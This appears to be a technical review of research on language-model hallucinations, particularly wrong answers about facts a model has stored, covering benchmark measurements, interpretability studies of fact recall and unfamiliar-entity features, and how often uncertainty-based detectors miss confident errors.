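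Inviting the model to say "I don't know" turned most confabulations into expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues do not count as hallucination. Semantic illusions therefore rose from 63% of hallucinations (62 of 98) to 94% (64 of 68), although their number hardly changed.

Calderon and colleagues count errors by fact, and a model fails a fact if it fails any one of four questions about it. With thinking enabled, GPT-5.2 had recall failures on 17.6% of the facts in WikiProfile and encoding failures on 6.8%, so recall failures account for 72% of the facts it failed. Their share of its wrong answers may differ.

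The four-question rule considerably raises the share of failures attributed to recall. Recall accounts for about 88% of the facts that GPT-5 failed when answering without thinking. If passing both direct questions or both reverse questions were enough, the figure would drop to about 60%, still a majority.

Recall failures made up 48% of the facts that Gemma 3 12B failed in WikiProfile, against HK+ shares of 8% to 12% for the slightly smaller models on TriviaQA. The comparison is loose because the questions and the models' training differ, but a gap this large probably comes mostly from how knowledge is tested. WikiProfile counts a fact as known even if the model can produce it only in the original context, whereas the six-answer test would usually count the same fact as unknown.

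Harder questions can lower the share of errors made despite knowledge within a single test, as they did for Llama. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro was more likely to fail to recall an encoded fact if the fact was rare. But rare facts were also more often not encoded at all, so recall failures made up 86% of its errors on rare facts, compared with about 97% on popular ones.

The 61% for Claude on Scientist QA also measures something different, because the model had to know the premises rather than the answer. Across the eight configurations, the share ranged from 36% for Claude with more reasoning to 80% for Gemini with more reasoning. Each question offered only two options, so a model could not invent a name. The researchers write that the benchmark diagnoses a controlled class of failures and does not measure how common those failures are in the real world.

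Lucky guesses could also inflate the 61%, because Claude had to answer only two yes-or-no questions correctly to show that it knew the facts. For 38% of its errors, it answered exactly one correctly, and for 1.3% it answered neither correctly. If every wrong answer to these questions had been a fair guess, about as many guesses would have been right by luck. Lucky guesses would then account for about 37 of the 61 percentage points, leaving 24%. This assumption is pessimistic, since a model can also answer wrongly because it has learned something false. For Claude with more reasoning, the same calculation gives a negative share, so fair guessing cannot explain all of its wrong answers.

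Real-Life Constrained QA, a companion benchmark, is an extreme case of the denominator problem. It consists of 500 everyday choices like the one about the car wash, and each question states the constraint that decides the answer. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The share of errors made with the deciding constraint in the prompt is therefore 100% for both models, even though DeepSeek made ten times as many errors as Gemini.

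### The effect of scale

The best evidence on model size comes from the four Gemma 3 models, which Calderon and colleagues tested on the same facts. Encoding failures fell from 85% of facts for the model with 1 billion weights to 23% for the one with 27 billion.

| Model | Facts encoded | Facts encoded but not recalled without thinking | Share of encoded facts recalled without thinking | Recall failures as a share of all failures, with thinking |
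|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 13.5% | 6% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 32.5% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 40.2% | 37% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 40.2% | 47% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 35.5% | 61% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 33.7% | 65% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 25.8% | 74% | 87% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but with thinking turned off they failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts in the benchmark. With thinking turned on, recall failures fell to 11–12%.

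Calderon and colleagues' figures for Gemma suggest that scaling increases both what a model stores and what it can access, although they conclude that it mainly increases storage and does not necessarily improve access. The smallest model directly recalled 6% of the facts it had stored, and the largest recalled 47%. Facts that were stored but not recalled still became more common, because the largest model had stored five times as many facts. The improvement in recall is more notable because the extra facts that a larger model stores are probably harder.

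Recall failures become more common at first as models improve, and then less common. With thinking, they affected 13% of facts for Gemma 3 1B, 33% for the 12B model, 32% for the 27B model and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro. Their share of all failures keeps rising across the table because encoding failures fall faster.

Only the Gemma rows come close to isolating the effect of model size. The OpenAI and Gemini models also differ in training, and their makers have not published their sizes. Simhi and colleagues' results do not show the effect of size either, because their three models are all about the same size. The encoding rates apply only to facts from Wikipedia. For facts that appear less often in training data, encoding failures would probably be more common and recall failures would make up a smaller share of all errors.

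### Newer models and ordinary use

All the models in these studies have successors, and evidence on the latest ones is less direct. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. They based these on questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

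The models can usually answer most of the questions behind this gap. If the variants are no harder than the originals, an error rate of about 3% per try, spread over the 14% of questions that a model doesn't consistently get right, means that it fails roughly one try in five on those questions. Such errors resemble hallucinations despite knowledge, because the model can give the right answer but sometimes doesn't.

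However, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Miscounting the objects in a picture is not a failure to recall a stored fact, so the gap between 97% and 86% does not measure the rate of HK+ errors. The gap does show that models that rarely fail on a single try still make intermittent errors on easy questions.

None of these studies measures how often either kind of error occurs in ordinary use. The Realistic prompts in *HACK* are the closest to ordinary use in their wording, since Simhi and colleagues modelled some of them on requests in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. But the questions that followed the prompts came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, but Simhi and colleagues kept only those with a single short answer. The HK+ rates given here also come from three small base models.

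To estimate the rates in ordinary use, researchers would need a representative sample of the factual questions people ask a particular model, answered under the settings people use. They would also have to test whether the model knows the correct answer to each question, including those it answered correctly, because they cannot calculate h from the wrong answers alone.

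## What differs inside the model

Most tests of what a model knows use only its answers. Other studies examine the computation behind those answers to find out whether a wrong answer about a fact the model knows arises differently from a guess. Most of these studies build on an account of how a model recalls a fact correctly.

### How a model recalls a fact

Besides attention heads, which move information between tokens, each layer of a language model has a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how these parts complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". Here Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation and "Apple" is the answer. They took about 1,200 sentences that each of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, completed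 correctly, and disabled parts of the computation to see which ones mattered. Their account has three steps:

1. Early layers enrich the subject. Their MLPs add related information to the hidden state of the subject's last token. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's hidden state pointed to words such as "football" and "NFL". Switching off the early MLPs in GPT-2 cut the share of such related words by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.
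2. The relation reaches the last token of the prompt. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the words outside the subject, the probability of the right answer fell by 35% to 45%.
3. Attention heads in the middle and upper layers extract the answer from the enriched subject and carry it to the last token. Blocking attention to the subject at these layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

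The extraction step selects one fact from many. Just before this step, the right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words associated with the subject's hidden state.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models but found that attention matters more than MLPs in models based on Qwen. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found a band of MLP layers in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models whose signal is strong for names, numbers and answers and close to zero for function words. The signal was weaker when the model wrote a hallucinated answer than when it wrote a correct one.

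Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, so their work does not show where recall breaks down in a wrong one. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) found that the early MLPs may add too little information about the subject, or the upper attention heads may fail to extract the answer. The first failure resembles ignorance, and the second resembles an error despite knowledge. The match is loose because a subject's hidden state also depends on the words before it, so a model might add enough information about the same subject in one prompt and too little in another.

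### Errors that depend on the subject

Cheang and colleagues used this account to sort wrong answers by how the model produced them. They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B each 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". They then blocked attention from the last token to the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed.

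Their measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the set of next-token probabilities before the block and Q the set after it, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P ‖ M) is the sum over all tokens v of P(v) × log₂[P(v)/M(v)]. The divergence is 0 if the block changes nothing and 1 if P and Q have no likely token in common. If the block changed the probabilities of two names from 80% and 20% to 20% and 80%, the divergence would be 0.28.

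A wrong answer is classed as an associated hallucination if its divergence is larger than the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated one otherwise. For example, a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, rather than Honolulu, is probably using a strong association between Obama and Chicago. If the model says that someone it knows nothing about was born in Portland, the person's name has little influence on the answer.

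Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated. For Mistral the share was 14%. Inside Llama, the associated errors looked much more like correct answers than like the other errors:

| Measurement in Llama-3-8B | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the subject's hidden state in layers 10–15, relative to correct answers | 1 | About 1 | About 0.95 |
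| Information passing from the subject to the last token | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Similarity between last-token states at layer 25 | About 0.2 | About 0.2 | About 0.5 |
| Next-token probabilities | Concentrated | Concentrated | Spread out |
| Share of answers about the least popular people | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Share of answers about the most popular people | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The length, or norm, of a hidden state is a rough measure of how strongly the model represents the subject. The third row gives cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In early layers it was about 0.9 for all three groups, because every prompt used one of four templates. Information about the person then made the states less similar for correct answers and associated errors. For unassociated errors, the states received less of this information, so they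 stayed more similar and the model spread its probability over many possible names.

Cheang and colleagues measured popularity by monthly views of a person's Wikipedia page. The share of errors that were associated rose from about 1% in the least popular group to 29% in the most popular. A model makes fewer errors about famous people, but a larger share of those errors comes from something it has learned about them. Correct answers outnumbered associated errors by roughly four or five to one in both groups, so popularity seems to increase both in similar proportion.

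Associated errors closely resemble correct answers, so detectors that use hidden states often miss them. Cheang and colleagues also found it harder to train a model to refuse the questions that lead to these errors.

### What the labelling method builds in

Some of these similarities follow from how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. They acknowledge this for the similarity in attention, because they count an error as associated only if blocking attention to the subject has a large effect.

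They treat two further experiments as independent evidence. In one they corrupted the hidden states of the subject, and in the other those of the last token. In both, the effects were again large for correct answers and associated errors and small for unassociated errors. The subject experiment is less independent than it seems, because a change in the subject's hidden state can reach the last token only through attention. If blocking that route has a large effect, corrupting the information that travels along it probably will too.

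The way errors were selected probably also contributes to the differences in similarity and in the spread of probabilities. When a model spreads its probability over much the same wide range of names for every person, hiding the person's name changes little, so the error counts as unassociated. Also, if most unassociated errors came from one of the four question templates, that alone would make their hidden states more alike. Comparing errors within each template would remove any such effect.

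The norm of the subject's hidden state and the popularity figures are better evidence, because neither depends on the last token. But the two are not independent. Earlier work that Cheang and colleagues cite found that names that appear often in training tend to have hidden states with larger norms. The 5% difference in norm may therefore reflect how famous the people are, and comparing errors about equally famous people would help show whether it does.

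The cutoff is also strict because it is the average for correct answers. Many correct answers fall below it, about half if the values are spread evenly around the average. An error that depended on the subject as much as a typical correct answer would then have about an even chance of counting as unassociated. The 16% for Llama is therefore probably an underestimate of the share of errors that draw on learned associations.

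The labels also don't show whether the model knew the right answer, because Cheang and colleagues classified only one greedy answer to each question. So an associated hallucination isn't necessarily a hallucination despite knowledge (HK+), but the two groups probably overlap, because models know more facts about famous people. Asking the same questions in other ways and counting the correct answers in each group would measure the overlap.

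### Following the right answer through the layers

A more direct approach is to compare two prompts about the same fact when the model answers only one of them correctly. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-2-7B-chat in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*. They wrote several prompts for each kind of fact and kept the facts that the model got right with some prompts and wrong with others. For example, it correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but completed "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information".

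Researchers used a method called the logit lens to follow an answer through the model. It applies the model's final output step to the hidden state at an intermediate layer, which shows what the model would write if it stopped there. A second method, the tuned lens, adds a correction for each layer because intermediate states are not always in the form the output step requires.

The probability of the right answer usually rose sharply around layer 20 of 32 with the successful prompts, but mostly stayed low throughout with the failing ones. For each kind of fact, Jiang and colleagues found the layer at which the right answer ranked first most often. At that layer, the right answer ranked first in 78% of successes and 31% of failures, averaged over all kinds of fact. In most failures, then, the model seems to have stored the fact but never extracted it.

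In some of the other cases, the right answer appeared in the middle layers, but MLPs near the end of the model then lowered its probability and raised that of the wrong answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes a similar late reversal when models count the letters in a word.

Wrong answers also developed differently from right ones. According to the tuned lens, the model often favoured the wrong answer from the earliest layers, before it had finished processing the question. This looks more like a default guess than the recall of a different fact. One would not expect this of an associated hallucination, which depends heavily on the subject.

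Two features of the study limit what it shows about hallucination. Jiang and colleagues count vague and irrelevant replies as errors too, and in a sample of about 200 errors, only just over half named a wrong person, place or thing. The reply about Isaac Barrow would not count as a hallucination here, since it asserts nothing false about his field. They also track only the right answer's first token, at the end of the prompt. If a model was about to start with an introductory phrase, that token would look improbable even if the answer came a few words later.

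Unlike Cheang and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues found no significant connection between popularity and the type of error, and only a weak one between popularity and how often recall failed. The results probably differ because Jiang and colleagues kept only facts that the model got right at least once, which would remove most of the obscure people who account for so many unassociated errors.

### Moving a successful computation into a failing one

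A later study avoids the problem of introductory phrases by showing the model three sample answers first and checking that its correct replies begin with the answer itself. In *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode* (which shares its main title with the paper by Sok and colleagues), Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters. They call an error readable if, somewhere in the middle layers, the first token of the right answer scores higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same type.

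Using the logit lens, Ruscio and Thompson found that 23% to 42% of the errors were readable, depending on the model. With a trained probe, the figure was 27% to 31%. Some of these results must be due to chance, since the right answer would rank above eight equally plausible alternatives one time in nine. A control probe trained on random labels flagged 10% to 15% of the errors, so perhaps 14 to 21 percentage points of the real probe's result are not due to chance. The methods often gave different results for the same error, and only 10% to 16% of the errors were readable by every method. Ruscio and Thompson therefore avoid calling a readable answer "known".

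Even when the right answer was readable, the model was not close to writing it. Ruscio and Thompson raised the final score of the right answer's first token to a level typical of correct answers, and the model then chose that token in 83% to 92% of all errors. This worked less often for readable errors than for unreadable ones in which the token had started about equally far behind. The experiment shows that raising the score is usually enough to change the first token, but it cannot show that the model had the fact, because the intervention uses the right answer.

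Their comparison of prompts comes closer to the definition of HK+. For each model, they found 18 to 45 questions that it answered correctly with one layout or instruction and wrongly with another. They took the last token's hidden state three-quarters of the way through the layers on the successful prompt, copied it into the run on the failing prompt, and let the model finish. The model then chose the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases. When the copied state came from a successful prompt about a different question, the model chose the right first token in at most 12% of cases.

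The copied state helped often enough to show that the last quarter of the model does not always suppress the right answer in a failing prompt. Much of the difference between success and failure must therefore arise earlier, which agrees with the finding of Jiang and colleagues that most failures lack a clear extraction step. The late layers still contribute, since copying only the outputs of the late MLPs from the successful prompt corrected the first token in 50% to 90% of cases.

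Common words also have an advantage at the output. In 67% to 82% of errors, the final state averaged across questions already favoured the wrong token over the right one, and this average state tended to favour tokens that are more common in ordinary text. This preference may help determine which wrong answer appears, but removing the direction associated with frequency corrected at most 5% of errors.

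### How a model registers that a name is unfamiliar

Ignorance leaves other traces in the model besides a weak representation of the subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for these traces in Google's Gemma 2 using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers call these vectors features, and many correspond to concepts people can recognise.

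"Do I Know This Entity?" tested a model on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. It counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. It then scored each feature by how much more often the feature was active on known entities than on unknown ones, or the reverse. The highest-scoring features distinguished known from unknown entities across all four types and appeared in the middle layers. A feature for known entities was active on "Michael Jordan", and one for unknown entities was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The features for unknown entities were also more often active on the titles of songs released after the model's training.

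When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened an unknown-entity feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer almost every question, even about a famous player. Strengthening a known-entity feature made it invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The added vector was large, about twice as long as the hidden state. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

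The unknown-entity feature also affects recall. It reduced how much the answer-extracting heads attended to the entity, even when the entity was familiar. This could help explain why so little information passes from the subject to the last token in unassociated errors, although Cheang and colleagues studied different models and questions.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, which had not been trained to refuse questions. They suggest that training for conversation repurposes an existing mechanism. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how this might work in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more interpretable stand-in for the model's MLPs, used it to trace how features influence each other, and tested the results by changing features in Haiku.

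*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a group of "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for known names and answers suppress this group. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, they suppress the refusal and Haiku answers "Basketball". Haiku apologises when asked about Michael Batkin, because the name is unfamiliar and nothing suppresses the refusal. Strengthening the known-answer features made Haiku name an apparently random sport for Batkin, such as chess.

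On this account, a model can hallucinate when a name is familiar enough to turn off the refusal but the model doesn't have the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, and when Lindsey and colleagues weakened them enough, Haiku refused to answer. It also refused when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

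The Karpathy error resembles an associated hallucination, since Haiku seems to have used information about his field to choose a plausible paper. Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a case of ignorance, but Haiku might have named one of his papers if they had worded the request differently. A feature that responds to familiar names cannot show whether Haiku had learned the answer, because a model can recognise a person without having learned a particular fact about them. Ferrando and colleagues' labels have the same limit, since a model can have learned two facts about a player but not the one a user wants.

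The evidence for the default refusal is also incomplete. Strengthening the unknown-name features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and most of the successful interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from those successes.

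A later study, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), found a more complicated mechanism for refusal. It broke the direction associated with refusal into features for hedging, politeness, formal language and apology. Only one of these features produced the opening word that caused a refusal. The study found no feature that marked a made-up answer. That would make sense if models make up answers simply because nothing triggered a refusal, but a sparse autoencoder can also miss features that exist.

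Features linked to ignorance can be active even when the model knows the fact. An August 2025 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that asking a model to play a child strengthened an "I don't know" feature on a question it could answer by default. The feature may partly reflect what the character is supposed to know, so its activity alone is weak evidence that a fact is missing from the weights.

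## Confident errors on facts the model knows

Most hallucination detectors rely on signs of low confidence. A model with no information favouring one answer tends to spread its probability over many, so repeated samples differ. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers and found that 77% use uncertainty to detect hallucinations or as a stand-in for them.

Low confidence should tend to be a better sign of ignorance than of failed recall, because a model that fails to recall a fact may settle on one wrong answer with strong links to the subject. But a model can also be confident without knowing the answer, for example when it answers "twelve" because a song's title contains that number. When recall fails, the right answer may still compete with the wrong one, which lowers the model's confidence in both.

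Kim and colleagues tested seven uncertainty-based detectors on two kinds of error. The detectors missed confabulations, which no rewording corrected, about as often as semantic illusions, which some rewording did (34% and 36%). When the researchers invited the model to say "I don't know", few confabulations remained, and the detectors missed half of them. Low confidence therefore helps detect many of the errors that look like ignorance, but in many of those cases a model would also answer "I don't know" if invited to.

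### Four combinations of knowledge and certainty

*HACK* classifies hallucinations by certainty as well as knowledge, using the labels HC+ for high certainty and HC− for low certainty. The first example in the table is a real error by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probabilities in the other three are invented.

| Category | Knows the answer | Certain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty misalignment (HK+, HC+) | Yes | Yes | Asked what gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off, the model answers "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98, although it gave "hydrogen chloride" to the plain question |
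| Hesitation (HK+, HC−) | Yes | No | The model places the Java Trench in the Pacific with a probability of 0.40, just ahead of the Indian Ocean at 0.38 |
| Uninformed guess (HK−, HC+) | No | Yes | The model says there are 12 pipers in the song, with a probability of 0.95 |
| Informed hedging (HK−, HC−) | No | No | The model says an obscure person was born in Portland, with a probability of 0.03 |

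The name "informed hedging" is misleading because the model doesn't have to write anything that sounds like a hedge. Certainty here refers to the model's probabilities and samples, so a reader would see the word "Portland" with no sign of doubt.

Simhi's group had already described the first category in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and called it CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". They study errors on known facts because a model that is certain of a wrong answer may have learned something false. Neither paper measures how often errors from ignorance are confident. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) calls confident errors of both kinds "delusions" and does not test whether the model knows the correct answer. It found that delusions persisted more often than other hallucinations after researchers trained models to reject wrong answers.

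### Three measures of certainty

The simplest measure is the probability of the first token of the answer:

C₁ = P(y₁ | x)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ is the token the model chooses. Simhi and colleagues skip opening words such as "The answer is", which say nothing about the fact. The second measure is the gap between the most probable token, a, and the runner-up, b:

C₂ = P(a | x) − P(b | x)

If "Pacific" has a probability of 0.40 and "Indian" 0.38, the first measure is 0.40 and the second is only 0.02.

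For the third measure, semantic entropy, the model answers the question ten times at a temperature of 1. A smaller language model groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Pacific" and "the Pacific Ocean" count together. If p(c) is the probability of meaning c, then

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

The sum runs over the different meanings, and a low value means high certainty. The entropy is 0 if all the answers agree, 0.33 if two meanings have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 if they have 0.5 each. Both papers print a version of the formula that gives each meaning equal weight. That version can't produce a value between 0 and 0.69 when the probabilities add up to 1, but *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reports values of 0.14 and 0.23. The experiments therefore probably used the version that weights each meaning by its probability.

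Semantic entropy can't flag a wrong answer that the model repeats every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the same output in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia passages.

The two token measures have a different weakness, since a model can be sure how an answer starts without being sure of the answer. For example, if a tokeniser splits numbers into digits, a model that knows only that an event happened in the last thousand years will give a high probability to "1" as the first digit of the year. This may help explain why confident errors start with shorter tokens than unconfident ones in both papers. Simhi and colleagues have no explanation for this pattern.

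The first token of a wrong answer may also fit the right one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* examined errors in which the first tokens of the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2. In about 80% of them, the model started with a token that fitted the right answer and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". In such cases, a high first-token probability does not show that the model was confident in the wrong person.

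### Where to draw the line

A cutoff is needed to turn these scores into the labels "certain" and "uncertain". Simhi and colleagues choose the value t that minimises

(number of errors with certainty above t) + (number of right answers with certainty below t)

The directions are reversed for semantic entropy. Suppose five errors have first-token probabilities of 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.90, and five correct answers have 0.40, 0.65, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95.

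| Cutoff | Errors above it | Right answers below it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The best cutoff is 0.60, or any other value between 0.50 and 0.65. One of the five errors is above the cutoff, so 20% of the errors are confident.

The share of errors that count as confident depends on the ratio of errors to right answers. Models get most known questions right, so suppose each right answer in the example stood for twenty. A cutoff of 0.60 would then misclassify 21 answers, and a cutoff of 0.35 would misclassify only three. The best cutoff would fall to between 0.30 and 0.40, and 60% of the errors would count as confident. Simhi and colleagues avoid such a low cutoff by using equal numbers of errors and right answers, which gives a higher cutoff and fewer confident errors.

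"Certain" here means only more certain than a cutoff fitted to the same model's answers. One published example of a confident error, from Gemma-2-9B, has a first-token probability of just 0.31. The share of errors that are confident is also the share that a detector with this cutoff would miss. No one would expect a real detector to catch every error, so the size of this share matters more than the fact that it is above zero.

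### How many errors are confident

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reports that 10% to 40% of errors on known facts were above the cutoff, using the school-project and Alice-Bob prompts. With seven groups of prompts, *HACK* puts the range at 9% to 43% across models, datasets and measures. The results for Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version show how much the share varies:

| Measure | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Natural Questions | Mistral-Instruct, TriviaQA | Mistral-Instruct, Natural Questions |
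|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6% | 39.6% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1% | 42.1% | 21.8% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 20.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% |

Instruction tuning did not consistently raise the share, partly because each model has its own cutoff, but it did raise the probabilities. With the school-project prompt on TriviaQA, about a fifth of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned model's errors had one of at least 0.9.

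A model is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.9 are right, so confident errors alone don't show the poor calibration that Simhi and colleagues describe. Their data for this prompt contain 1,338 errors by Mistral-Instruct and 16,512 right answers. About 270 of the errors, a fifth, had a probability of at least 0.9. If even half of the right answers did too, about 97% of the answers at that level would be right. The model had already answered all of these questions correctly six times, so the data can't show how well calibrated it is in general. They do show that few of its confident answers to such questions are wrong, though a user would have no sign of which ones.

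Confident errors also appear in larger models. Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its errors as Gemma-2-9B, or slightly more so. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* extends the comparison to models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. It examines errors in which the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.2 but began its response with a token that did not fit that answer. From the smallest to the largest instruction-tuned model, the average probability of the wrong token rose from 0.31 to 0.57 in Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. In base models it stayed around 0.3 at every size. Scale therefore seems to make models more confident in these errors only when combined with instruction tuning.

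Some supposed confident errors may be right answers. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* gives six examples, one per model, and two of them are doubtful. Gemma-2-9B answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area. That is the standard term in ecology, and it fits the question better than the listed answer, "biodiversity". The instruction-tuned Gemma answered "Molly Parker" when asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. Parker played her in the 2018 series, but the dataset lists June Lockhart, who played her in the 1960s series. Six examples are too few to estimate how often this happens. But such labelling mistakes are probably more common among confident errors than among other errors, because models often give a high probability to correct answers. The filters for synonyms and similar wording would not catch these mistakes.

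### Whether the same errors recur

Simhi and colleagues tested whether confident errors are accidents, with a different set of questions scoring above the cutoff each time the prompt changes. They used Jaccard similarity to measure how much the sets of confident errors from each group of prompts overlapped. They compared this with the overlap between random subsets of the same size, drawn 10,000 times from the model's HK+ errors.

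Confident errors overlapped more than random subsets in every model, on both datasets. With first-token probability as the measure of certainty, the similarity for Mistral on Natural Questions was 40.6% for confident errors and 13.6% for random subsets. With semantic entropy, the figures were 18.2% and 6.4%.

This rules out the idea that a model's certainty varies at random from prompt to prompt. It is a weak test, however, because selecting errors by any stable property of the question would give a similar result. Errors on questions about sport, for example, would also overlap far more than random subsets.

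The least confident errors are a better baseline than random subsets. For Mistral on Natural Questions, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reports a similarity across its two prompts of 34.5% for the most confident errors, 28.9% for the least confident ones and 12.5% for random subsets. The least confident errors therefore show about three-quarters of the same excess over chance. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, the figures were 36.5%, 14.4% and 8.0%, so the least confident errors show less than a quarter of the excess. High-confidence errors are unusually persistent in that model, but in the base models much of the effect arises because certainty in general depends on the question.

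Simhi and colleagues conclude that these errors are "fundamentally distinct from other hallucinations", but recurrence across prompts alone doesn't establish a separate mechanism. A simpler explanation is that some questions have a wrong answer that competes strongly with the right one. When asked who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, Mistral-Instruct answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99, although it had correctly named the publisher, Scholastic, when given the question without added text. Rowling's name is so strongly associated with the book that many prompts could produce this error. An ambiguous question with two right answers would also produce confident "errors" under several prompts.

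*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* gives some support to the idea of a strong competitor. It describes two ways in which a model can start with the wrong token despite giving the right answer substantial probability:

- The right answer's probability is split between different spellings. In one case, "Saint Basil's Cathedral" and its other names had about half the probability, divided mainly between "Saint", "St" and "C", and the model chose "Mos", the start of "Moscow", with 0.31.
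- The right answer's probability is almost all on one token, but a wrong token has more. This was the usual pattern in large instruction-tuned models. In the largest Qwen model, the wrong token was on average 1.65 times as probable as all the right answer's first tokens together.

The first pattern produces something like hesitation, and the second something closer to a confident error. The paper attributes both to the way instruction tuning concentrates probability on fewer tokens. On that account, the same process also produces confident right answers, and a confident error requires only that a wrong answer be the most probable one.

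Simhi and colleagues could use their existing data to test whether a strong competing answer causes these errors. If it does, the model should give the same wrong answer under different prompts, and that answer should often be the second most likely one when the model answers correctly. Their current overlap figures count questions rather than answers, so they don't show whether the wrong answers match.

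### Scoring remedies on confident errors

A method can catch most errors and still miss nearly all the confident ones. *HACK* introduces the CM-Score to measure this:

CM-Score = (confident errors on known facts that the method prevents) / (all confident errors on known facts)

The strict version, CM-Score, counts an error as confident only if it is confident by all three measures, while the flexible version, CM-F, requires just one. Suppose a model makes ten errors on known facts, of which six are confident by at least one measure and three by all of them. A method that prevents seven of the ten errors could still have a CM-F of only 0.50, if it prevents three of the six, and a CM-Score of only 0.33, if it prevents one of the three.

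Simhi and colleagues tested methods that mostly work by abstaining, which means withholding an answer that looks unreliable. They averaged the results over six models:

| Method | How it decides | Result on confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (instruction-tuned models only) | Asks the model to reflect on its answer, or uses another prompt meant to improve accuracy | Lowest CM-Score and the largest drop from its general results |
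| Certainty | Abstains when samples vary or have low probabilities | Second-lowest, and far below its accuracy on errors in general |
| Standard probe | Abstains when a classifier trained on layer 15 flags the hidden state | Higher, with only a small drop |
| Probe trained with extra confident errors | Works in the same way, but with confident errors raised to 65% in training | Highest, by 1 to 5 points over existing methods |

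Certainty methods do worse partly because the test includes only errors where the model appears certain, which puts any method that looks for uncertainty at a disadvantage. The result still shows that changing the measure of uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. Among the certainty methods in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, checking how many samples differ left the most errors in place, but first-token probability and average sample probability also missed a notable share.

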